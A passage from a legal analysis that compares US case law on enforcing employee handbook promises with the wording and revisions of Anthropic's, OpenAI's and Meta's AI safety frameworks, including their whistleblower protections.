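| Courts enforce it only if the commitment is explicit | New York, Texas | *Weiner* (1982), *Burwell* (2006) |
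| Courts mostly refuse to enforce it | Missouri, Florida, Georgia | *Johnson* (1988), *Quaker Oats v. Jewell* (2002), *Doss v. City of Savannah* (2008) |
| The question is open | Indiana, Rhode Island, and New Hampshire for job security | *McCalment v. Eli Lilly* (2007) |
| A statute governs dismissal | Montana | None |

### Missouri and Texas

A Missouri appeals court let Sherrill Johnson's wrongful discharge suit against McDonnell Douglas go ahead, but in *Johnson v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1988) the Supreme Court of Missouri held that the state had no "handbook exception" to at-will employment. The court reasoned that an employer that issues a handbook on its own has not made its staff an offer, so they have nothing to accept. Florida and Georgia courts also treat handbook promises as only statements of policy, as Kansas did in 1976.

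This rule can hurt employers too. According to ALFA International, a federal appeals court cited *Johnson* in deciding whether an arbitration clause in a handbook was a binding contract. If issuing a handbook is not an offer, an employer cannot easily claim that its staff accepted the terms that favor it.

Texas courts do not rule out handbook contracts, but they read an employer's words very strictly. In *Matagorda County Hospital District v. Burwell* (2006), a dismissed employee relied on a public hospital's manual, which said that employees "may be dismissed for cause". The Texas Supreme Court held that the hospital had not agreed to dismiss them only for cause. The court was right as a matter of logic, because permission to dismiss people for one reason does not forbid dismissing them for another. In *Woolley*, the New Jersey court had asked what a reasonable employee would infer, and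 found a just-cause promise in a list of the ways employment could end.

Spoken assurances are no more binding in Texas. The state's highest court set out its rule in *Montgomery County Hosp. Dist. v. Brown* (1998), and Justice Edelman restated it in a concurring opinion in *Miksch v. Exxon Corp*. The employer must "unequivocally indicate a definite intent to be bound" not to dismiss the employee except in clearly specified circumstances. Telling an employee that she will keep her job as long as her work is satisfactory is too indefinite, and so is promising to dismiss her only for good cause. Charles Toussaint and Walter Ebling won in Michigan on assurances of this kind but would probably have lost in Texas. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2020) still applied the rule when it rejected an employee's argument that his company's manual had changed his at-will status.

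Ruth, the dispatcher, would lose in Missouri even if her handbook had no disclaimer. In Texas she could argue that dismissal for poor work after two written warnings is a clearly specified circumstance. But she would also have to show that the freight company meant to be bound, and a sentence in a handbook may not be enough.

### California

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, so its law probably covers more of the largest AI developers' staff than any other state's. Section 2922 of the state's Labor Code provides that a job with no specified term "may be terminated at the will of either party". This is a presumption, and the parties can agree otherwise without putting it in writing. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), the California Supreme Court listed evidence that might show such an agreement, including the employer's policies and practices, the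 employee's length of service, assurances of continued employment, and industry custom.

John Guz's lawsuit tested how far that list went. Bechtel, an engineering company, hired him in 1971 at $750 a month. By 1992 he earned $5,940 a month as a supervisor in a six-person unit that produced management information for a Bechtel division. The division's new president was unhappy with the unit's size, cost and performance. In December 1992 Bechtel closed the unit, moved its work to another office and laid Guz off.

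In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), Guz argued that more than twenty years of raises, promotions and good reviews implied a promise to dismiss him only for good cause. Justice Baxter disagreed. He wrote that raises and promotions are themselves the reward for good work, and that if they also brought job security, employers would have a reason not to promote people. The division's president had testified that Bechtel dismissed people only for a good reason or for lack of work, but there was no evidence that employees knew of this practice.

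Bechtel's written policies were better evidence. One allowed it to dismiss people for poor work "provided" it had told them what was wrong and given them a chance to improve, and another set out how it would rank employees. Baxter held that a jury could find that these policies were part of Guz's contract. Although Bechtel had distributed its layoff guidelines mainly to supervisors, the same might be true of them, because they were formal and detailed and some employees knew that Bechtel had followed them before.

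Bechtel pointed to a disclaimer in the first of these policies, which stated that employees had "no employment agreements guaranteeing continuous service" and that Bechtel could dismiss them at its option. Baxter thought this left room for an understanding that Bechtel would follow its own rules when dismissing someone. A company can refuse to guarantee jobs and still agree to follow a procedure before dismissing anyone, which is close to the distinction New Jersey judges later drew in *Maselli*. Baxter did not rule out that a clear enough disclaimer could settle the matter.

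Guz gained little from this. Bechtel's duty to warn poor performers did not apply when it closed a whole unit, even if it did so partly because of poor work. The court left open only whether Bechtel had broken its own rules in choosing whom to lay off or reassign. Guz also could not rely on the duty of good faith implied in every contract, because that duty protects the terms the parties agreed to and cannot add new ones. Four months earlier, in *Asmus*, the same court had let employers withdraw job-security policies after reasonable notice.

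A signed at-will agreement protects a California employer much better than a handbook disclaimer. Baxter noted that most courts applying California law had refused to let an implied understanding override an at-will clause in an agreement the employee had signed, though he listed several decisions that went the other way. He did not need to resolve the conflict, because Bechtel was relying on a policy and not a signed agreement. If Ruth had signed an offer letter saying that either side could end the job at any time, she would probably lose in California even if the company had promised her two warnings in a handbook with no disclaimer.

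The paper she signs must be an agreement, however. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), by the law firm Seyfarth, describes a 1999 case in which an employee proved an implied contract despite at-will wording in the job application. The same form said that the employer did not intend to create an employment contract. In a 2012 case, *Sparks v. Vista Del Mar*, a California court refused to enforce an arbitration clause in a handbook because the employer had said the handbook was not a contract, much as Michigan's judges had in *Heurtebise*. Handbook disclaimers have also continued to fail since *Guz*. Seyfarth's 2024 edition cites a 2008 case in which the Salvation Army could not overturn an employee's victory, although several of its handbooks had said that employment was at will.

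Amazon and Microsoft are based in Washington State, where an employee must prove that the employer promised specific treatment and that they justifiably relied on the promise. New York, where several large developers have offices, is stricter.

### New York

Walton Weiner was working at the publisher Prentice-Hall when McGraw-Hill recruited him in 1969. McGraw-Hill's representative assured him that the company dismissed people only for just cause. Weiner signed an application form that made his job subject to the company's handbook, which promised dismissal for "just and sufficient cause only" and only after practical steps to help the employee improve had failed. He turned down a raise Prentice-Hall offered him to stay and gave up the benefits he had built up there. McGraw-Hill promoted him over the next eight years, then dismissed him in 1977 for "lack of application".

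In *Weiner v. McGraw-Hill, Inc* (1982), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, let his claim go to trial. Judge Fuchsberg relied on four facts in combination:

- McGraw-Hill had used the assurance to get Weiner to leave Prentice-Hall.
- The application form incorporated the assurance.
- Weiner had turned down other job offers in reliance on it.
- His supervisors had told him to follow the handbook strictly when he wanted to dismiss his own staff, because the company could otherwise face legal action.

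Fuchsberg told the trial court to consider the parties' writings, negotiations and conduct as a whole. That approach could have helped employees with weaker evidence, but New York's Court of Appeals ended that possibility five years later.

Alexander Sabetay was a director of financial projects at the drug company Sterling. He said that Sterling dismissed him for refusing to take part in tax avoidance and slush funds and for reporting them to his supervisor. Sterling's accounting code required every employee to report illegal payments, with penalties up to dismissal for those who did not. Sabetay argued that Sterling had therefore agreed not to dismiss people for obeying the code. He also argued that Sterling could dismiss him only on the seven grounds for termination listed in its personnel manual.

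In *Sabetay v. Sterling Drug, Inc.* (1987), Judge Bellacosa described *Weiner* as a case about an express agreement and refused to extend it to implied ones. The accounting code merely suggested standards for employees' work, and Sterling had given the manual to only a few managers, not including Sabetay. Bellacosa wrote that any larger change to employment law was best left to the legislature, which had already protected some employees against abusive dismissal. Judge Hancock felt bound by precedent to agree but called the result "particularly unfortunate", because Sterling could dismiss Sabetay for an act that it could also have dismissed him for failing to perform.

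Hancock's objection is persuasive. If a company can punish an employee for not following a policy, she has good reason to expect it not to punish her for following it. New York's rule protects employers from disputes over vague assurances, but Sterling's instruction was not vague.

Lower courts have mostly applied *Sabetay* strictly. In *McPherson v. U.S. Clearing Corp* (1995), the Appellate Division rejected a claim because the employee could only infer a just-cause promise from the manual. Three years later the same court let a claim proceed against an employer that had distributed its manual to 30,848 people and promised discipline for "good and sufficient cause". According to a judge's opinion published by the New York Courts, what remains of *Weiner* requires that the employer made the employee aware of an express written policy limiting its right to dismiss her, and that she relied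 on it to her detriment "in accepting employment". The state's highest court held in *Lobosco* (2001) that an explicit disclaimer defeats the claim.

Ruth would very probably fail this test, whatever her handbook promised. The freight company gave her the handbook a few months after she started, so it cannot have persuaded her to take the job. In New Jersey she would not have to prove reliance.

### Sections 2.05 and 2.06 of the Restatement

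The American Law Institute's Restatement covers handbooks in two sections. Under section 2.05, a policy statement binds an employer if the employer gave employees the statement or access to it, on paper or electronically, and the statement, "reasonably read in context", limits the employer's power to dismiss. The section does not require employees to have read the statement or relied on it, so on this point it is closer to *Woolley* and *Toussaint* than to the law of New York or Washington.

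Under section 2.06, the employer may change or withdraw the statement for the future if it gives reasonable advance notice or makes the new version reasonably accessible. Until then, the statement binds the employer. The change applies to new recruits and to everyone who keeps working, but it cannot take away rights that employees have already earned or undo a promise on which someone has reasonably relied to her detriment.

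The drafters based these rules on estoppel, a principle that stops someone from going back on a position that others were entitled to rely on. They called unilateral contract "a conceptually awkward fit" because employees rarely know what is in a handbook when they accept a job or decide to stay. Their model was a government agency. If a licensing agency publishes a rule that it will hold a hearing before it revokes a license, it must hold the hearings while the rule is in force, even if it did not have to adopt the rule. It can later repeal the rule for future cases.

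The comparison explains why an employer must keep a promise that nobody bargained for but can withdraw it without anyone's agreement. These two rules are hard to explain together under contract law. In *Asmus*, the California majority reached the same result through unilateral contract, but the dissent had a strong case that ordinary contract law did not allow it.

Befort mainly objects that the rationale is new. A restatement is supposed to describe the law, but most courts that enforce handbooks use unilateral contract, and he wrote that no state had adopted the agency theory. He made this point on behalf of a group of labor law scholars while the Restatement was still a draft, and *A Consumer Warning For The Restatement Of Employment Law* quotes it at length. He also doubts that the comparison to agencies fits, because an agency's procedural rule concerns how it will decide people's rights,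 whereas an employer's promise about dismissal is itself one of the terms on which people work. His colleague Matthew Finkin argues that employees who worked for years or passed up other jobs, partly because they expected fair treatment, cannot get those years or jobs back.

The drafters gave practical reasons for letting employers withdraw promises. They thought it unreasonable to assume that an employer meant to bind itself permanently with a statement nobody had bargained for, and unworkable for a large company to get every employee's agreement to a change. Yoder agrees and shares Justice Griffin's worry in *Bankey* that an employer could owe different things to different people. Finkin replies that employers already manage this when they close a pension plan to new staff and keep it for existing ones. His example shows that different terms can coexist, but a manager who had to check which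 handbook edition covers each person before every dismissal would have a harder job than a payroll office running two pension plans.

Befort also notices a gap in the reasoning. In *Bankey*, the Michigan judges let the employer end its promise because it would also lose the benefit of having made it. But an employer that adds a disclaimer and leaves the promise in the handbook may keep that benefit, because employees can still read the promise and believe it. Section 2.06 also requires only notice roughly equivalent to the original notice, so an employer that handed out its first handbook without explanation can hand out the revised one the same way.

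The Restatement's drafters wrote in a comment that a prominent disclaimer may show that a statement is only "hortatory", meaning encouragement without legal force, but that the wider context and the employer's other policies may show otherwise. A judge could cite this comment in support of *Dillon*, where Vermont sent a promise with a clear disclaimer to a jury, or of *Ferrera*, where Colorado treated the disclaimer as decisive. Befort complains that the comment gives courts little help on the most important question, the effect of a disclaimer, since nearly every American employer now uses one. He also accuses the Restatement of giving boilerplate disclaimers "determinative weight", but the comment does not go that far.

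Hillman (2015), in *Drafting Chapter 2 of the ALI's Employment Law Restatement*, considers the chapter a helpful framework and thinks it was bound to leave much for courts to work out, whereas Befort asked courts not to follow its advice on disclaimers and changes. Judges in California and Michigan could adopt section 2.06 without changing any results, because they already let employers withdraw handbook promises after notice. Courts in Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois and Wyoming would have to abandon their own decisions, which require the employee's agreement, something new in return, or both.

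### Did handbook contracts cost jobs?

The dissenting judges in *Weiner* feared that the decision would drive employers out of New York. Fuchsberg answered that nothing suggested this had happened in California, Michigan or Massachusetts, whose courts had gone further. Economists later tested the related worry that employers hire fewer people when dismissing them becomes riskier. State courts adopted the implied-contract exception at different times, so researchers could compare employment in states with and without it.

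Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006), in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, estimated that the implied-contract exception reduced state employment rates by 0.8 to 1.7 percent. The initial loss was largest for women and less-educated workers, who change jobs more often. In an earlier working paper, Autor and colleagues found that older and more-educated workers, who are most likely to sue under the exception, appeared to bear the longer-term costs. They found no robust effect on jobs or wages from the public-policy and good-faith exceptions.

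Earlier estimates had ranged from no effect on employment to very large losses. Autor and colleagues reanalyzed the two leading studies and attributed the disagreement to weak methods in one and to how the other classified important court decisions. Moreno quotes a rise in Michigan unemployment of 0.8 to 1.6 percent, which looks like an earlier version of their estimate. If so, he misdescribed it, because they measured the fall in employment across many states.

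The estimate depends on when each state adopted the exception, which is hard to decide for a state like New York, where *Weiner* seemed to adopt it in 1982 and *Sabetay* took much of it back in 1987. It also leaves out the value of greater security to people who kept their jobs, and it doesn't show how much the exception reduces hiring now that most employers use disclaimers. That effect is probably smaller, since a company that can avoid a binding promise with a clear one-page disclaimer has less reason to hire fewer people. Schwab, a law professor and one of the three economists, later helped draft the Restatement, which leaves employers free to use such disclaimers.

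## What do AI safety frameworks say about their own binding force?

Many handbook cases depended on whether the company wrote "will" or "may", and whether it told readers that it was promising nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI qualify the promises in their safety frameworks in several ways. However, the court in *Woolley* recommended that employers state plainly that a handbook contains no promises, and Anthropic's current policy has no such statement.

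Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document for their own safety practices and another for legal compliance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the company's own approach to catastrophic risks. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework meets the requirement in California's SB 53 that large developers publish a framework on how they assess and manage such risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the company's own practices, including those that go beyond the law, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the European Union.

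The table sorts the wording in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's governance framework by type, next to the closest wording from the handbook cases.

| Type of wording | Example | What it covers | Closest handbook wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "our voluntary framework" (Anthropic) | The whole policy | "a guide to our policies" |
| Denial of commitment | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" (Anthropic) | Goals in a separate safety roadmap | Valley's "not a contract of employment", which may have covered only part of its code |
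| Discretion | "as appropriate", "where appropriate and practicable" (OpenAI) | Choice of safeguards, estimates of risk | Chevron's "consideration should be given" |
| Condition on rivals | "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (Anthropic) | Delaying a very capable model | Pacific Bell's "so long as" |
| Right to change | "We will continually update the RSP" (Anthropic) | The whole policy | ITT's "amend, modify or cancel" |
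| Firm promise | "We commit to the following governance measures" (Anthropic) | Reporting, review and approval | "We will give two written warnings" |
| Statement that nothing is a contract or promise | None in Anthropic's policy | | The notice in *Woolley* |

### "Voluntary" and "not hard commitments"

The first word Anthropic uses to describe its policy is "voluntary," but voluntary adoption does not by itself prevent a policy from being binding. It means that no law required the company to write the document, which is true of nearly every promise that courts enforce. Blue Cross also adopted its manual voluntarily, and Justice Levin still held the company to it in *Toussaint*.

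People who work on AI policy often use "voluntary" more loosely, to mean unenforceable. The Center for AI Safety used it that way when it called these policies "voluntary and unenforceable". Readers who know that usage might take the label as a disclaimer, but others probably would not, and the New Jersey judges in *Nicosia* wanted a disclaimer that an ordinary reader could understand.

Anthropic comes closest to denying binding force outright when it describes its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards. It calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress openly. Anthropic (2026) used stronger words in the post announcing the third version of the policy, where it described the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also gave "non-binding descriptions" of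 safeguards it was planning in 2024.

Anthropic has described particular plans as non-binding, so it knows how to write such a disclaimer. A lawyer arguing that the rest of the policy is a commitment would start with that fact. Liquid Air's list of offenses that justified immediate dismissal strengthened its promise to warn drivers about all other offenses, and a disclaimer that covers only the roadmap may similarly strengthen the argument that the other sections are binding. Anthropic could reply that its staff were writing for regulators, researchers and the press, and probably did not have handbook cases in mind.

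The denial is also not entirely consistent. Anthropic's policy contains a table of dangerous capabilities, with a column for what the company itself plans to do about each. Several entries come from the roadmap, and Anthropic introduces them with "We will". A footnote explains that the column summarizes "commitments drawn from other sections of this policy and associated artifacts". Anthropic therefore describes the same goals as commitments in the footnote and as not hard commitments in the introduction. The Vermont majority in *Dillon* called this sort of thing a mixed message.

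One of the roadmap goals is more exact than most handbook promises. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways to trick its models into giving forbidden answers. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that would be at least as good as all those people together at finding ways past the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the results of its public bounties from April to September. Anthropic wrote "We will establish" even though it had said the goal was not binding. Its most precise undertakings on safeguards are often the ones it has disclaimed, perhaps because a company is more willing to name a date when missing it would bring only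 embarrassment.

### Definite thresholds and indefinite responses

OpenAI wrote most of its governance framework in the present tense. The company says it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and "maintains" a plan for responding to incidents, and that one purpose of the framework is to document its "current technical and organizational processes". In *Strass*, Judge Schwelb read Kaiser's manual as a description of its ordinary practices that created no duty to continue them. A description is harder to read as a promise, though the framework's legal purpose complicates that for a regulator.

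OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of several specific dangers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known threat. It reaches the third tier for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. OpenAI warns that its approach to harmful manipulation is exploratory, and that its tiers for loss of control, apart from those on self-improvement, may "evolve substantially". This implies that the tiers for weapons and cyberattacks are more settled.

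OpenAI's framework is much less specific about which safeguards follow from each tier. Its safeguards section does not attach particular measures to particular tiers, and says instead that OpenAI "tailors these measures" to the model and its release, "as appropriate". The Washington court in *Thompson* asked for a promise of specific treatment in a specific situation. OpenAI defines the situation but does not commit to a specific treatment.

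In the firmest sentence of that section, OpenAI states that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless" it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. This wording is mandatory, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI would break this rule if it released a model whose risk was plainly above a level it had called acceptable, without adding safeguards. In less clear cases, an outsider would have trouble proving a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study of twelve developers, found the same difficulty across the industry.

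OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, and this practice makes its discretion less worrying. Past practice mattered a good deal in Vermont, and a company that always resolves doubt in favor of caution gives readers some reason to expect it to continue.

Anthropic keeps much the same discretion but names the people who hold it. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". An employer that reserved the power to interpret its own handbook would be in a strong position against most employees. However, Wakefern had reserved a similar power and still lost, because it had not made clear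 that it could ignore its disciplinary steps.

### What Anthropic commits to

The tone changes in the fourth section of Anthropic's policy, which opens with "We commit to the following governance measures". Among other things, Anthropic undertakes to

- share the final, unredacted version of each Risk Report, its regular assessment of the dangers its models pose, with at least 200 employees;
- let staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, investigate the reports promptly, protect the people who made them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter;
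- refrain from imposing non-disparagement clauses that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public;
- commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures.

These read much like the disciplinary steps in Richard Mettille's handbook. Each specifies an action and when to take it, and several concern the company's own employees. Anthropic also makes definite promises outside this section, such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analyzed, it will publish an analysis within 30 days.

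Almost all of the firm promises are about who must see, review or approve something, and very few are about what Anthropic may build or release. Anthropic likewise limits the yearly outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An employer makes a similar choice when it promises two warnings but keeps the power to dismiss, and courts have found such procedural promises easier to enforce than general assurances of fairness.

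One promise in Anthropic's policy is almost impossible to break. When the company describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If Ruth's freight company had promised either to give two warnings or to record that it had not, she could not have complained about being dismissed without a warning, as long as the company recorded it. The promise is more useful to the public than it would be to Ruth, because outsiders mainly want the record.

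### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's promises to hold back a model are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". They mostly concern what it calls a highly capable model. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it comes with a rough doubling of the usual pace of AI progress that plausibly results from automated research.

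| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, and to delay as needed until it does |
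| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the second only if every rival is careful. Neither applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. That situation is likely, and it is when people would most want to know what Anthropic will do. For cases outside the table, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing". Chevron's promise to its employees was also a promise to consider, and the Washington court found it unenforceable.

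Anthropic does accept a procedural duty in such a race. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its rivals are dangerous anyway, its chief executive, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the Risk Report. The Trust is an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors.

These conditions resemble Pacific Bell's business-plan clause, which the California majority thought nobody could measure. Anthropic concedes at the outset that it will often know too little to tell whether one of the situations has arisen, and will then have to rely on its "best judgment". That is more candid than Pacific Bell's assurance that its condition was no "easy out". It also means that nobody outside the company could easily show that a promise to delay had come into force.

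### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic's earlier promise had no such structure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that under the first version the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

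The third version, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that general commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. It also writes that the old policy had promised to keep its models' risks acceptable "without regard to" whether other developers would do the same.

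Anthropic gave three connected reasons. First, its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned toward competitiveness. Third, it might be impossible for one company to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states' hackers is "currently not possible".

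Anthropic could have kept the old promise and defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet. A lawyer might have expected a company to do this quietly. To its credit, Anthropic rejected the option because it would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Its main argument for the change is that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It admits that "this situation has not yet arisen".

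The best objection to this is Chief Justice George's complaint in *Asmus* that Pacific Bell dropped its promise just when employees most needed it. By its own account, Anthropic put in place the safeguards it adopted in May 2025 at a reasonable burden, and gave up the general commitment before reaching the levels where keeping it might have been very burdensome. A promise to pause is of little use if it lasts only while pausing is manageable. But Anthropic changed the policy openly, before it had reached those levels, and published its reasons. It had also come to doubt that pausing alone would make anyone safer, whereas Pacific Bell never suggested that its managers would be better off without job security.

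In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and *The Next Web* reported that the organizers cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The Swedish site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also attacked the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) credits the company with taking "bold stands", some at substantial cost, and finds its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. The new wording leaves more to the company's discretion, so readers have to rely more on judgments like this about its character.

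Anthropic had answered part of the criticism in April, when it revised the policy to make clear that it "remain[s] free" to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate. The company acknowledged that it already had this freedom, so the revision did not restore what the critics had lost. Its later conduct is a better answer. On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which puts the company's own measures under the heading "Voluntary Actions". Anthropic chose to pause much as a manager whose handbook says "may" can still choose to give Ruth her two warnings, though she couldn't count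 on them next time.

### Changing the policy

Anthropic calls its policy "a living document". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences. This procedure is more demanding than any that employers in the handbook cases had to follow, but it doesn't guarantee readers advance notice. Courts in Michigan and California expect reasonable notice before an employer withdraws a handbook promise, so same-day publication would be hard to defend there.

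The company uses this power often. Of the nine versions since 2023, five took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some added obligations. In April, for example, the trust gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic had also promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance, but in July it reduced this to at least 200 employees, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. The original promise was among the governance measures to which Anthropic "commits", so a new version can weaken even the policy's firmest commitments.

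An earlier revision shows how precise wording can work against a company that tries to follow it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had fallen short of the "full letter" of its requirements in a few cases. It finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the numerical safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the deadline to six months and replaced the margin with a more general requirement, concluding that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies.

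The reasons are sensible, since a rushed test may be worse than a late one. But an employment lawyer would recognize the pattern of a company that writes an exact rule, discovers that it has broken the rule, and rewrites it so that the same conduct would comply next time. Anthropic goes further in its current policy, describing fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid" and preferring to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its systems are safe. This may be the better test technically, because nobody knows which controls will matter in two years. But it is a weaker promise, because it is easier to check whether a control is in place than whether an argument is strong.

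OpenAI reserves a similar power, stating that it will update its governance framework as its processes and the law change. It is also revising the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rewrite began after OpenAI's Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. In *Bankey*, Justice Griffin warned employers against suspending a rule just as it was about to protect someone, and rewriting a safety policy as a model nears one of the policy's limits invites the same suspicion. However, OpenAI has also introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent to its computing costs, which is at least some evidence that it is not just trying to escape its own rules.

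## Could an AI developer's staff enforce its safety framework?

An AI developer's engineers are in much the same position as employees with a handbook, and some promises in safety frameworks cover how the company will treat them. Those promises are the most likely to bind a developer. Courts in Washington and New York have decided similar cases about companies that promised not to punish staff for reporting wrongdoing.

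### What the developers promise

Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it supports that promise with a detailed procedure. Whether they report anonymously or by name, staff can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient will be a board member. Anthropic must document its findings and correct any breach it confirms. Any non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company, must leave current and former employees and job candidates free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists.

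Meta is less far along. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* states that employees who report breaches in good faith "will be explicitly protected" from retaliation, but this protection is part of a protocol that Meta is still developing. All reports will ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two also decide whether to approve models for release, so an employee may have to report a bad decision to the person who made it.

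OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy prohibits retaliation against staff who raise issues, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. But former employees have said that OpenAI made them give up the right to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's nondisclosure agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. AIWI also reports that Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns.

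### Korslund v. DynCorp

Steven Korslund was the lead engineer in a group that maintained fire systems at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State. From early 1997, he and two electricians, Virginia Miller and John Acosta, reported safety problems, overtime abuse and misuse of government funds at DynCorp, the contractor that ran the group. Korslund sent a director a fifteen-page memorandum listing 29 concerns. The three alleged that managers and colleagues harassed them for it. Korslund lost his title as lead engineer, and the electricians got written warnings after they were slow to move their equipment from one vehicle to another. Korslund and Miller went on medical leave and did not return, while Acosta stayed.

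DynCorp wrote in its ethics booklet that "disciplinary action will be taken" when a supervisor retaliates against someone who reports a violation. It argued that this wording left the company too much discretion to be a promise. In *Korslund v. Dyncorp Tri-Cities Services* (2005), Justice Madsen of the Washington Supreme Court accepted that DynCorp could choose the punishment but found that it had no discretion over whether to punish. She distinguished the booklet from Chevron's layoff policy, which used the word "should." The workers had evidence that DynCorp did nothing.

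The company also argued that only a dismissed employee could sue, and that Korslund had signed a job application accepting at-will employment. Madsen rejected both arguments. She thought a signed at-will form should not let an employer make promises without having to keep them. DynCorp had given Korslund the booklet every year, made him acknowledge receiving it, and required him to attend a training session.

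The workers still had to prove that they knew about the specific promise and stayed in their jobs because of it, and the court sent the case back to the trial court to decide that. The Washington Supreme Court overruled *Korslund* on other grounds in 2015, but a later Washington decision still quoted its test for promises. The workers lost a separate claim that DynCorp had violated public policy, because a federal statute already protected nuclear whistleblowers, but that statute did not stop them from suing over the company's own promise. This matters for AI developers because California now has a whistleblower statute for their staff.

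Washington's rule may cover staff at Amazon and Microsoft, but these claims are hard to win. Appeal judges upheld the dismissal of a specific-treatment claim by Kirsten Wiley, a marketing director in Microsoft's research group (Washington Courts). Employers can also reword their policies. The law firm Dorsey (2006) took *Korslund* as a reason to leave management as much discretion as possible.

### Lobosco v. New York Telephone

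Anthony Lobosco had worked for New York Telephone, part of NYNEX, for 27 years when NYNEX gave all its employees a Code of Business Conduct in 1995. NYNEX told them to report illegal or unethical acts and wrote that it "assures protection against any form of reprisal" for doing so. The next year, Lobosco was due to testify for the company in a lawsuit against some of its contractors. He said that its lawyers pressed him to give testimony he did not believe was accurate, and that he told them a colleague had concealed documents. The company dismissed him in August 1996, officially for not reporting his contacts with the opposing side.

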